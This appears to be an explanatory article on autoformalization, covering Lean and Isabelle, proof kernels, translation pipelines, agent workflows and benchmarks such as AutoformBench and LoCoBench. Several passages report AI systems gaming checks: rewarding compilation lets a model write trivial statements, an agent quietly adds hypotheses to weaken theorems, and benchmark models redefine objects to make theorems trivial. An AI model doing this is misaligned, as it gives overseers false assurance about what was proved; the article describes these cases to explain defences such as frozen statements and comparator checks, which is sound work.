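# Autoformalization: translating informal mathematics and reasoning into machine-checkable form

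## What is autoformalization, and what does a proof checker guarantee?

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer program can check. Mathematicians have long done this by hand, which is slow. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. Hales, who first proved the conjecture, now describes automatic translation as a practical reality.

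Language models have made the method more useful and more urgent. A model can write pages of fluent argument in seconds, and a false step may look just like the true steps around it. Min, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that models reasoning in ordinary language tend to invent facts and contradict themselves, and that human authors also skip steps and gloss over delicate cases. Someone has to check the argument line by line to find such faults, which takes far longer than a model needs to write it. A proof checker can do this work mechanically, but only for arguments in its own formal language, so an informal argument must first be translated accurately.

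### The proof assistant and its kernel

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. It checks them down to the basic rules of logic. Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, and it is the proof assistant mathematicians now use most.

Users of a proof assistant write proofs with short commands, called tactics, that tell it to simplify an expression, for example, or to argue by induction. Programs expand these commands into long chains of small inferences. Because the programs are large and may contain mistakes, a proof assistant also has a kernel, a small component that checks the finished proof and alone decides whether to accept it. A bug in a tactic can waste the user's time, but it should not produce a false theorem, because the kernel would reject the faulty proof. Naskręcki (2026) applies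 the same reasoning to AI in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, arguing that nobody needs to trust the model that proposed a proof, since only the kernel can accept it.

Most Lean mathematics also builds on Mathlib, a shared library that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. By Hales's count it now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors. An author who needs a standard inequality cites it from Mathlib instead of proving it again.

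### A worked example

The sentence "for every natural number there is a larger prime" and its proof fit into four lines of Lean. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, ∃ for "there exists" and ∧ for "and". Lean ignores the text after each double dash, which is a comment.

```lean
theorem larger_prime (n : ℕ) :          -- a person must read this
    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by  -- and this
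  obtain ⟨p, hle, hp⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (n + 1)  -- the kernel checks this
  exact ⟨p, hle, hp⟩                    -- and this
```

The first two lines are the statement. They mean that for any natural number n, there is a natural number p that is greater than n and prime. That matches the English sentence, provided that `Nat.Prime` means what a reader expects. Mathlib defines `Nat.Prime p` to mean that p is irreducible, a general notion from algebra (quoted in Eugster, 2024, *rename Nat.prime_def_lt'' to Nat.prime_def*, a thread on the Lean community's forum). A separate theorem, also checked by the kernel, shows that this is equivalent to the familiar school definition, that p is at least 2 and has no divisors except 1 and itself. If the library had defined `Nat.Prime` to mean "odd number", the same two lines would still compile, meaning that Lean would accept them as well formed,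 and a proof would be easy to find.

The last two lines are the proof, and a person can skip them. They call a theorem from Mathlib which provides, for every n, a prime p ≥ n. Applied to n + 1, it gives a prime that is at least n + 1 and so larger than n. The library's own proof, which LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite* displays in full, is a version of Euclid's argument, and the textbook chapter *Number theory* presents the same idea in ordinary words:

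1. Multiply all the numbers from 1 to n to get n!, and add 1. The result is not 1, so it has a smallest factor p greater than 1, and this factor is prime.
2. Suppose that p ≤ n. Then p is one of the numbers in the product, so p divides n!.
3. Since p also divides n! + 1, it divides the difference between the two, which is 1. No prime divides 1. So p must be larger than n.

Each of these steps has its counterpart in the Lean proof, along with the name of the library lemma that justifies it. (The argument yields p > n, slightly more than the p ≥ n that Mathlib records.)

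A translator also has to choose among several ways to state the claim. ZIB's *Infinitude of Primes* (2024), a Lean tutorial from the Zuse Institute Berlin, lists five ways to say that there are infinitely many primes, including that the set of primes is infinite and that every finite set leaves out some prime. It proves all five equivalent, so any of them will do. For a less familiar theorem, there may be no proof that the candidate versions are equivalent.

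The same claim could be written in Isabelle as `fixes n :: nat shows "∃p. prime p ∧ n < p"`, with the same division of labour between reader and machine. The underlying logic is different. Isabelle uses classical higher-order logic with fairly simple types, while Lean uses a richer type theory, close to that of the older assistant Coq (now Rocq), in which a type can depend on a value, so that "lists of length n" can be a type. *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2019) compared these and other foundations and found that people had already formalized very complex mathematics in each. Szegedy reports that most people who run large formalization projects care more about the size of the existing library than about the foundation.

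### What acceptance means

If the kernel works properly, its acceptance of a proof means that the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and in the files it imports. An axiom is a claim that the system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones: two propositions that imply each other are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and related elements become equal in the quotient. Users can add more, and a proof that relies on a false axiom does not show that its statement is true, even if the kernel accepts the proof.

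The placeholder `sorry` works through the same mechanism. An author who cannot yet prove a step writes `sorry` in its place, and Lean compiles the file with a warning. In the notes for Brown CS1715, a university course taught in Lean, the proof of the prime theorem is complete except for a `sorry` in place of the proof that the smallest factor of N! + 1 is prime. Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to Lean's documentation. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that come in through other theorems. This is useful because the editor displays its mark of success beside a theorem even when an earlier result it depends on contains a `sorry`.

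*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs like deliberate attempts to mislead and recommends an additional check with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes the theorem into a "challenge" file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The AI system then submits the same theorem with a proof. Comparator confirms that the two statements and all the definitions they use match exactly, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It can also run the proof through several independently written kernels. These checks protect the statement in the challenge file from tampering, but they can't show that it was the right statement, and the manual leaves that judgment to a person.

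### Two tasks, and three links that can break

The prime example combined two tasks that researchers usually keep separate. *Statement autoformalization* translates what a theorem claims, without its proof. *Proof autoformalization* takes a fixed formal statement and a written proof, and produces a formal proof. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so a system can make many attempts and keep one that the kernel accepts. No comparable check exists for statements. As Naskręcki stresses, the kernel checks a proof against a statement, but it does not check whether the statement matches what its author intended.

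Proof autoformalization also differs from automated theorem proving, where any valid proof will do. Min and colleagues use "proof autoformalization" only for the faithful translation of a particular argument. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the kernel accepts any valid proof, whether or not it follows the original argument.

Between a written argument and Lean's approval, then, three things can go wrong.

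*The statement may not match the source.* Changing one symbol in the example, from "and" to "implies", turns the claim into `∃ p : ℕ, n < p → Nat.Prime p`. This compiles and has a one-line proof using p = 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the condition n < p is false, and an implication with a false condition counts as true. The theorem is correct but worthless, and a reader who only glances at it could easily mistake it for Euclid's.

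*The formal proof may not follow the written one.* Suppose a student tries to prove that there are infinitely many primes by claiming that n! + 1 is always prime, which is false because 4! + 1 = 25. A system asked to formalize this proof might instead use the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, as Mathlib does, and the kernel would accept the result even though the student's argument is wrong. People also make such substitutions on purpose. In *(auto)formalization, but why*, Lee (2026) recounts how contributors to a project on sphere packing replaced a technical part of Maryna Viazovska's proof with a more direct argument that was easier to formalize. Such changes matter a great deal to someone judging the original reasoning, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds.

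*The checker may be faulty.* A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Running several kernels guards against a bug in one of them, but not against a mistake they all share.

### From synthetic sentences to language models, 2018 to 2022

Training a neural translator requires pairs of informal and formal sentences, but hardly any existed for mathematics when the first neural attempt at autoformalization was made. The Kepler project provided about 500. In *First Experiments with Neural Translation of Informal to Formal Mathematics*, Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018) created more pairs by translating formal text into informal text. They used a program that converts the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, into readable LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematicians. This gave them about a million pairs. They trained a recurrent neural network, then common in machine translation, on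 947,231 of these and tested it on 105,247 others.

The best version reproduced the correct Mizar sentence exactly in 65.73 percent of cases. But more than half of the test sentences also occurred in the training data, because proofs repeat many stock steps. On the 48,102 that did not, the rate was 47.77 percent. Exact matching counts synonymous formulas as errors, and Wang and colleagues found many of these among the misses. A larger concern is that a program had written all of the source text by fixed rules. The network was therefore partly learning to undo those rules, and the results don't show how well it would have translated prose written by mathematicians.

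In a programme first drafted in 2019 and published in 2020, Szegedy, then at Google, argued that autoformalization was the most promising route to machines that reason well in general. Szegedy reasoned that everything one can specify precisely counts as mathematics, so a system able to learn any branch of it would have a general ability to reason. Such a system needs an enormous number of worthwhile statements to practise on. These have to come from books and papers, because nobody knows how to make a machine pick out interesting theorems by itself, and people have formalized only a small fraction of what they know. Translation and reasoning would then improve together, because a better reasoner can fill larger gaps in an informal proof and a better translator provides more material to reason about. Szegedy expected machines to surpass humans at general reasoning within a decade.

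Szegedy states that the argument applies to other sciences only if someone has first formalized them precisely. Szegedy also foresaw that the loop could fail within mathematics if the test for accepting translations were too weak, because mistranslations would enter the training data and make the translator steadily worse. Direct translation also seemed too fragile, since mathematical prose relies on assumptions that may be stated many pages away. Szegedy instead proposed a system that would explore true formal statements and look for those close to a rough numerical representation of the informal text.

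Direct translation turned out to work better than this suggested. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues gave general-purpose language models a few examples of English problems with their Isabelle versions, a technique known as few-shot prompting. The main model was Codex, which OpenAI had trained largely on computer code. Although Isabelle text made up at most 0.18 percent of its training data, Codex correctly translated a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that no function f on the non-negative integers satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. The translation assumed that such a function exists and set a contradiction as the goal.

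Wu and colleagues then checked the translations of 150 competition problems by hand and judged 38 of them (25.3 percent) perfect. The most common fault, in 46 cases, was a failure to match an informal phrase to the right formal definition. Codex often failed to use Isabelle's function for a maximum when a problem asked for "the greatest possible value", and it once invented a predicate called `linear`. Codex did better at translating formal statements into English, getting 29 of 38 more or less correct, though the standard was more forgiving.

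In the same project, Codex translated 3,908 problems, and 3,363 of the results, or 86 percent, were syntactically correct Isabelle. Given the 25 percent from the hand check, most of these well-formed translations were probably wrong. Wu and colleagues still used them to improve an automated prover. They had it attempt the statements, trained it on the proofs it found, and repeated the process once, which raised its success rate on miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, from 29.9 to 35.2 percent. The unreliable translations may have helped because a prover can learn from a valid proof even when the problem was mistranslated. The translator was not retrained, so the experiment did not test whether a translator that learns from its own output would get worse, as Szegedy feared.

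## How does an AI system translate mathematics into Lean or Isabelle?

The first systems built on language models translated mathematics in a series of steps fixed by a programmer. By late 2026, agents had largely replaced these systems. An agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and choose its next step. Agents still use most of the older methods, which build on one another.

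### Translating a statement

Few-shot prompting, the method of Wu and colleagues, requires no training. The prompt gives the model a few translated examples, and the model then formalizes a new statement. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) used a prompt with twelve examples for undergraduate exercises. For statements from research projects, they also tried including the preceding part of the Lean file to show the model which definitions were already in use.

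A model can also learn from a much larger set of pairs, if one is available. In 2023 Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate the contents of Mathlib into English, then trained models on the resulting dataset, MMA, to translate English into Lean. Wu and colleagues had found that language models translate better from formal to informal than the reverse, and GPT-4's wording varies more than the rule-generated English that Wang and colleagues used. The Lean in each pair compiles because it comes from a working library, but the English may be wrong, and a model trained on such a pair learns the mismatch.

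Even a trained model may not know what the library calls a particular notion. Retrieval addresses this by searching Mathlib for relevant definitions and theorems and adding them to the prompt. Poiroux and colleagues illustrate the problem with a translation that used a type called `IrratNum`, which does not exist. Mathlib instead has a property called `Irrational`, which a real number may or may not have. The following are three attempts at "the sum of a rational number and an irrational number is irrational", with `sorry` in place of the proofs:

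```lean
-- 1. rejected: Mathlib has no type called IrratNum
theorem attempt_1 (q : ℚ) (x : IrratNum) : Irrational (q + x) := by sorry

-- 2. compiles, and says what the English says
theorem attempt_2 (q : ℚ) (x : ℝ) (hx : Irrational x) : Irrational (q + x) := by sorry

-- 3. compiles, but is false: nothing says that x is irrational
theorem attempt_3 (q : ℚ) (x : ℝ) : Irrational (q + x) := by sorry
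```

A search for "irrational" would have prevented the first error by supplying the right name. But Lean also checks that every operation applies to the right kind of object, and models' translations often failed this check too. In the studies that Poiroux and colleagues reviewed, which used prompting, generated pairs and retrieval, 4 to 57.2 percent of translations passed it. The best reported accuracy on ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises, was under 19 percent.

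Poiroux and colleagues noticed that the rejected translations were often only slightly wrong, so they had the model generate many candidates for each exercise. They discarded those that failed Lean's checks and chose one of the rest by a rule such as a majority vote. With 50 candidates per exercise, the accuracy of GPT-4o on ProofNet rose from 31.0 to 45.1 percent. Results were still improving after 1,000 candidates. The batch often contained a correct translation, and the main difficulty was picking it out.

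A repair loop keeps a failed attempt and sends it back to the model with Lean's error message. The model then revises the code until it compiles or the budget runs out. In the example, an error about `IrratNum` could lead to the second attempt, but it could equally lead to the third, which removes `IrratNum` and with it the hypothesis that x is irrational. The third attempt is false, because q + x is rational when x = 0, but a loop that stops as soon as the code compiles would accept it. Compiler feedback is therefore a better guide to whether a statement is well formed than to whether it is faithful.

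### Rewarding meaning as well as compilation

Reinforcement learning uses the same feedback to change the model itself. The model writes several translations of one statement, a program scores them, and training makes the translations with above-average scores more likely. The simplest score is 1 for a translation that compiles and 0 for one that does not. But the statement `True` always compiles, so a model could get full marks by writing it whatever the source. A model could also raise its score in less obvious ways, for example by leaving out hypotheses that are awkward to express.

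Researchers have tried to close the loophole by also rewarding translations that preserve the original meaning. StepFun-Formalizer, which the Chinese company StepFun released in 2025, compares each translation with an existing reference translation. The model receives the reward if an automatic procedure can prove that each statement follows from the other. The test is demanding, but it works only for problems that someone has already translated correctly.

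*CriticLean* (2025), from ByteDance and Nanjing University, uses a language model as a judge to decide whether the formal statement matches the English. It applies reinforcement learning to the judge, not the translator. The training set contains 4,000 translations, half of them correct, with comments from human experts. The reward is 1 if the judge's verdict agrees with the expert label and is in the required format, and 0 otherwise. To train some versions of the judge on subtler mistakes, the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors from a checklist into correct Lean statements.

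The trained judge then joins the repair loop. A translator writes a statement, Lean reports any errors, the judge comments on the meaning, and the translator tries again. *CriticLean* used this loop to build a collection of 285,957 formal statements. The judge's verdicts could also be used as a reward for training the translator, but the translator would then learn to satisfy the judge even when the judge is wrong.

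### From a written proof to a formal one

A formal proof needs many more steps than a written one, because human authors leave out what they consider obvious. In 2022 Jiang, Welleck and colleagues published *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, a method for Isabelle that divided this work between a language model and older automated provers:

1. *Draft.* A person or a language model writes a proof in ordinary language.
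2. *Sketch.* A language model turns the draft into a formal outline. It states each intermediate claim in Isabelle but leaves the proofs of these claims blank.
3. *Prove.* Automated provers try to fill the blanks. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool passes each claim to several external programs that search for proofs, and then rebuilds what they find as steps that Isabelle's kernel accepts.

Euclid's argument, for instance, would become a sketch with the claims "p divides n!", "p divides n! + 1" and "p divides 1", and the provers would have to prove each one. The language model supplied the overall plan, which the provers could rarely find alone, and the provers filled in the details that the model tended to get wrong. On competition problems, the sketches raised the provers' success rate from 20.9 to 39.3 percent. A single gap too large for the provers of the time made the whole attempt fail.

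Later pipelines tried to follow the written argument more closely. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier systems aimed for code that runs and often lost the logical structure of the original proof. Its pipeline first maps how the proof's steps depend on each other, then formalizes each step as a separate lemma that may use only the steps it depends on.

### Why a mistranslated problem is still a problem

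Automated provers have since become much stronger, partly because translation gave them more problems to train on, as Szegedy had hoped. Min and colleagues consider autoformalization the most scalable way to turn informal mathematics into training data.

Google DeepMind trained its prover AlphaProof on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each formal statement, and Lean checked any it found. Many of the translations were imperfect, but they were still useful for training, because a proof or disproof that Lean accepts is valid for the formal statement whatever the English source said. For example, the third attempt above is a mistranslation, but a prover could still learn from it by finding that setting q and x to 0 disproves it. The prover that Wu and colleagues trained probably benefited from mistranslated problems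 in the same way.

This tolerance has limits. A mistranslated statement may be so easy that a prover learns nothing from it, and if too many statements have contradictory hypotheses, the prover may mostly practice finding contradictions. The argument also applies only to training. People translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand for AlphaProof, because a proof of the wrong statement would have earned no points.

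### Agents replace the pipeline

An agent can look up a definition, write a statement, run Lean, read the error, return to the source paper and revise its plan, in whatever order the work requires. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that formalizing a paper this way in February 2026 was far from trivial and produced very poor code, but that by November the process was much easier and the code much better. Taylor reserves "autoformalization" for work in which the model writes the Lean with little human input, and uses "semi-autoformalization" when a person guides the definitions and statements.

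Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026) that they had to design or use special workflows when they started early in the year, but that this is now largely unnecessary. The guide provides a basic set of prompts for any paper that is under 150 pages and relies only on Mathlib and its own contents.

Isabelle users have had similar results. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes formalizing the main theorem of a recent paper in financial mathematics, a subject in which Traytel claims no expertise. A tool gave the AI agents the same live view of Isabelle that a human user has. The main prompt did little more than name the paper and ask for a formalization. Traytel then encouraged the agents to continue and occasionally advised them to search Isabelle's archive of proofs before formalizing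 a new concept. Claude Fable 5 worked until it reached its usage limit, and Claude Opus 5 continued from its notes and plans. The proof took three weeks and came to more than 100,000 lines.

More elaborate organization does not always help. In *Formalization of Landau damping in the Vlasov–Poisson equations in Lean*, Bedrossian (2026) formalized a theorem about how electric disturbances in a plasma die away even without collisions between particles, working from lecture notes that only sketched the proof and contained some small errors. Bedrossian's first workflow was too disorganized for a large project. The second coordinated five agents and sometimes ran without any help, but it handled unexpected problems poorly, and at times keeping its records seemed to take more effort than the formalization.

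Bedrossian found only the third workflow useful. The agents first worked out the whole proof in ordinary language and checked its calculations with SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra. Three agents (a planner, a formalizer and an auditor) then converted it to Lean. Bedrossian advises starting the Lean stage with a scaffold that states the final theorem and the main lemmas but leaves their proofs empty. When an agent gets stuck, it should return to ordinary language, because agents reason poorly directly in Lean. This workflow resembles *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, but the agents now write the draft, the sketch and the missing proofs, and can return to an earlier stage when a later one fails.

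### One workflow from start to finish

*Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a complete workflow for large projects in Lean, using the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem as its example. The theorem limits the size of the set of points where a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. One agent, the orchestrator, assigns work to the others. The orchestrator was Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026.

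1. *Sources.* Armstrong puts several papers with different proofs of the theorem into a folder. The orchestrator asks GPT-6 Astra to find the proof best suited to formalization, and an Opus agent checks its findings.
2. *Blueprint.* A Claude Sonnet agent writes a detailed outline of the chosen proof in ordinary language. Someone who starts from a single well-written paper can skip this step.
3. *Dependency graph.* The orchestrator has the agents turn the outline into a map of the proof. Each point on the map is a statement, and arrows show which statements imply which others. Agents can then work on separate parts at the same time.
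4. *Frozen statements.* Agents write the main theorems and the key propositions and lemmas in Lean. The project then freezes these statements, so that no agent can change them again.
5. *Writing and auditing.* Up to eight GPT-6 Luna agents and four Sonnet agents fill in the rest. Sonnet carries out the audits, and the orchestrator can replace up to two of the Lunas with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol for difficult parts.

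Human teams already used blueprints, which Zhu, Monticone and colleagues define in *LeanArchitect* as dependency graphs that link the written mathematics to its formal counterparts. Min and colleagues objected that experts still need a great deal of time to write a blueprint detailed enough for a machine, so the approach could not scale. Armstrong and Kempe had the same experience in April 2026 with *Formalization of De Giorgi–Nash–Moser Theory in Lean*. They supplied detailed blueprints themselves and stepped in whenever the work stalled. Six months later, Armstrong was letting a model produce the blueprint.

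Freezing the theorem statements prevents an agent from weakening them. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), a post from a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, describes an agent that added hypotheses to some theorems while formalizing results about rounding a number twice. An added hypothesis makes a theorem weaker and usually easier to prove, and Lean accepts the change. When the user noticed the additions and asked the agent to remove them, it tried to derive them from the original hypotheses, and sometimes got stuck and asked whether it really had to remove them. An agent that cannot edit a statement has to prove it as it stands or report failure. Freezing also preserves any mistakes in the statements, so someone has to check them before they are frozen.

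Once the statements are fixed, most of the remaining work can go to cheap models. Armstrong estimates that Luna gets about 80 percent of it right and Sonnet and Sol can correct the rest. This is economical because the kernel needs very little compute to reject their bad proofs. Armstrong recommends a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, preferably both. A project with twelve agents also needs a server with many processors, because the agents all compile Lean code at once.

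Armstrong and collaborators completed these projects and several others within two or three weeks:

| What they formalized | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, and the existence of Leray weak solutions | about 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Two further regularity theorems for the Navier–Stokes equations | about 48 hours | 208,000 |
| A 145-page paper by Armstrong and Vicol on anomalous diffusion | about 36 hours | 270,000 |
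| A paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol on solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations | 1 to 2 days | 87,000 |

The first of these is not much shorter than the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took about 20 work-years. But line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, since agents can write long-winded code and a theorem with little support in the library needs more code. The times also leave out earlier work that a project may build on. Another of the projects, a 381,000-line formalization of Armstrong, Kuusi and Loher's paper *Homogenization at a polynomial scale in high contrast* (2026), used a library that Armstrong and Kuusi had already built for the same subject.

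The models in these workflows change within weeks. For that paper, Claude Fable 5.1 was the orchestrator, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote most of the code. For *Coarse ellipticity and De Giorgi–Nash–Moser theory in the optimal range* (Armstrong, Avelin and colleagues, 2026), Opus 5.5 orchestrated and checked the work while GPT-6 Luna and Sol wrote the code. Both projects also restate their main theorems using only Mathlib's definitions, so a reader can see what a theorem claims without first learning the definitions that the agents introduced. For the homogenization paper, Lean also checks separate proofs that connect the restated theorems to the rest of the code.

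### Why missing definitions are harder than missing proofs

Translation is easiest when Mathlib already contains the notions that a theorem mentions. If it does not, the system has to build them first. Min and colleagues describe the formalization of a theory as a tower, with Euclidean geometry as their example. The bottom layer consists of primitive notions, such as points, and axioms about them. Angles and triangles come next, then notation and basic lemmas, and finally the theorems people set out to prove. The best method they cite correctly translated 71.4 percent of the theorems at the top, but people had built all the lower layers. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a human project that began in 2020, mathematicians had to formalize substantial parts of a new theory before they could state their target theorem in Lean.

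Armstrong and Kempe ran into this problem in April 2026. Their theorems concern equations whose solutions may not be smooth enough to differentiate in the ordinary sense. Such solutions belong to Sobolev spaces, which use a weaker notion of derivative, and no proof assistant had the version they needed, for functions on a bounded region. They wrote about 20,000 lines of code to build it before they could start the main argument. For example, textbook proofs insert a truncated version of the solution, cut off at a chosen height, into the equation without further justification. In Lean, they first had to prove that the truncated function still has a weak derivative, which required a chain rule and several other results about Sobolev spaces.

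Armstrong and Kempe also had to choose among definitions that are equivalent on paper. A textbook author can simply state that a weak derivative exists, but many later arguments in the project had to refer to the same derivative, so they packaged each function with a specific one. Mathlib has a standard way of treating two functions as equal if they differ only on a negligible set. Using it required so many background checks that Lean could exceed its limits, so they had to work with plain functions instead. A poor choice of definition may become apparent only thousands of lines later, when a proof that should be routine turns out to be impractical.

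A missing proof is a simpler problem than a missing definition, because Lean can check every attempted proof, and a bad proof of one lemma doesn't affect the others as long as it is replaced. Lean can't check whether a definition captures the intended concept, and every theorem that uses a wrong definition inherits the error. Retrieval can't help either, because the definition isn't in the library.

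*AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested agents on 341 tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources. Mathematicians experienced in Lean wrote and audited each target statement. The agent received this statement and the informal proof, and had to write the formal proof and any missing definitions and lemmas. The leading models largely had difficulty with the same tasks. Success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether the model could build the missing definitions and lemmas.

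## How much mathematics can be formalized automatically today?

By late 2026, the best agent could prove about four in five theorems in a test of advanced textbook mathematics, once experts had written the formal statements. Agents had also finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had expected to take years. Two years earlier, the best systems usually failed to translate even the statement of an undergraduate exercise.

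### Tests that became too easy

Two of the standard early tests, miniF2F and ProofNet, measure different skills. miniF2F contains 488 olympiad and high-school problems already stated in a formal language, so a system only has to prove them. ProofNet tests translation by pairing each of its undergraduate exercises with a formal statement, which the system has to produce from the English.

The best methods that Poiroux and colleagues reviewed in 2024 translated between 16.1 and 18.9 percent of ProofNet correctly. Poiroux and colleagues also found mistakes in 118 of the Lean 4 entries in ProofNet's answer key, or 31.8 percent, and published a corrected version. Before the correction, a program that scored translations against the key could mark a correct one as wrong.

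The prover that Wu and colleagues trained in 2022 solved 35.2 percent of miniF2F. VIASM (2026), lecture notes for a course in Hanoi, puts the best scores at around 90 percent and calls the test essentially saturated. The notes also report that the best score on PutnamBench, a set of 672 Lean problems from a competition for university students, rose from single digits in early 2025 to about 99 percent within 18 months. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems that reported solving all 672 by September 2026. But a perfect score is weak evidence that a system can formalize a chapter of a book, because competition problems are short and Mathlib already contains the notions they mention.

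### AutoformBench: proving theorems from advanced textbooks

Arnal, Rammal and colleagues designed AutoformBench, the set of 341 tasks described above, to test this. Most of its 24 sources are notes for advanced courses at MIT, on subjects from algebraic geometry to probability. Experts with doctoral-level training wrote the formal statements, and other experts reviewed them. An agent can consult the textbook passage, run Lean, search Mathlib and spend up to $200 on each task.

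According to Arnal and colleagues, many models tend to cheat, for example by redefining a mathematical object so that the theorem becomes trivial. The grader therefore copies only the agent's proof files into a fresh version of the task. Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends, checks that the statements and definitions are unchanged, and a second, independent kernel rechecks the proof. A task counts as solved when software has accepted a complete proof of a statement that people had checked.

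| Model | Developer | Tasks solved (of 341) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 281 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 211 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 201 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 181 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 180 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google DeepMind | 179 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 165 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 152 | 45% |
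| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 150 | 44% |

These models came out between May and September 2026. Each had one run per task, but luck seems to have had little effect on the results. When two of them tried 72 tasks three times each, both got the same result every time on 69. The evaluation cost about $125,600, or about $41 per run, and more than 60 percent of that went to failed runs.

All nine models solved 129 of the tasks, no model solved another 59, and Astra missed only one task that another model solved. Some subjects were harder for all of them. For example, Astra proved all 25 theorems in high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of 27 on elliptic curves.

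Arnal and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to theory missing from Mathlib. Of Astra's 281 solutions, 73.3 percent introduced new definitions and 92.9 percent used additional lemmas. This supporting material made up 94 percent of the code in the finished proofs. A typical proof was 300 lines long, and the longest was 2,640. The more code Astra needed for a task, the fewer models solved it (a correlation of −0.84). This fits their explanation, although an intricate proof also takes more code even when Mathlib has all the definitions it needs.

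The agents relied heavily on Lean's feedback. On the 230 tasks with a single proof to fill in, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 with tools but only 6 when it had to answer at once without them. The textbook helped surprisingly little. In a separate comparison, Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the informal source and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 and 133. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the models' existing knowledge of mathematics. The scores therefore measure how well a model can prove a known theorem in Lean more than how well it follows a written argument. A model might do worse on a new paper with an unfamiliar argument, though Armstrong's projects suggest that agents can handle new papers too.

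The people preparing the statements also found a mistake in a source. One text gives a formula for the smallest value that a certain kind of function F takes on the subsets of a set V:

min F(A) = F(V) − min ‖s‖₁

Here s ranges over certain vectors whose entries add up to F(V), and ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Suppose that V has one element, F(V) = −3, and F is 0 on the empty set. The smallest value of F is −3. The only possible s has the single entry −3, so the printed formula gives −3 − 3 = −6. The correct version halves both terms on the right, giving −1.5 − 1.5 = −3. An exact translation of the printed formula would have been false, so the benchmark uses the corrected version.

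### LoCoBench: writing the statement as well

In LoCoBench, the system also has to write the formal statement. In *AIProver*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark's test set from 771 theorems that had no public Lean version. Of these, 700 came from the library of Mizar, the older proof assistant that also supplied the 2018 training data, and 71 came from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. A coding agent wrote the English versions of the Mizar theorems, so most of the English source text is again machine-written, though more varied than the rule-generated sentences of 2018.

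A translation counted as correct only if it compiled, contained a complete proof and passed four checks of its meaning. Two language models each did two of these checks, comparing the Lean code with the formal original, and the English source with a translation of the Lean code back into English. Jana and colleagues did not score whether the formal proof followed the written one, because they knew of no reliable way to check this.

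Each system had four attempts at a theorem, and one correct attempt was enough:

| System | Compiles | Correct, with a complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, single answer without tools | 89.4% | 23.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Codex and AIProver | 98.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Code and Numina-Lean-Agent | 100% | 72.5% |
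| Claude Code and AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |

Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. This Codex is a different system from the model of the same name that Wu and colleagues used. AIProver and Numina-Lean-Agent are systems built for Lean that a coding agent can call. In the combined systems, the coding agent plans the work and AIProver writes the Lean code.

AIProver starts from Leanstral-1.5, a Mistral model that anyone can download. Its training alternates between two steps. A coding agent rewrites the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and decides what happens after each answer. Reinforcement learning then adapts the model to the new harness. An unfinished proof of the right theorem earns a reward of 0.50 out of 1, more than the 0.30 for a complete proof of the wrong theorem. As in the training of StepFun-Formalizer, a theorem counts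 as right if a program can prove it equivalent to a reference translation.

The rise from 41.9 to 79.8 percent is large, but it is less certain than an AutoformBench score because it depends on language models' verdicts. AIProver had also trained on Mizar theorems from other papers, which may have given it an advantage on this test. Lean cannot determine which of four attempts is right, so a user would still have to work that out. Results also varied by subject. With AIProver, Claude Code got 95 percent of the theorems right in ring and group theory and 92 percent in number theory, but only 70.7 percent in logic and related fields.

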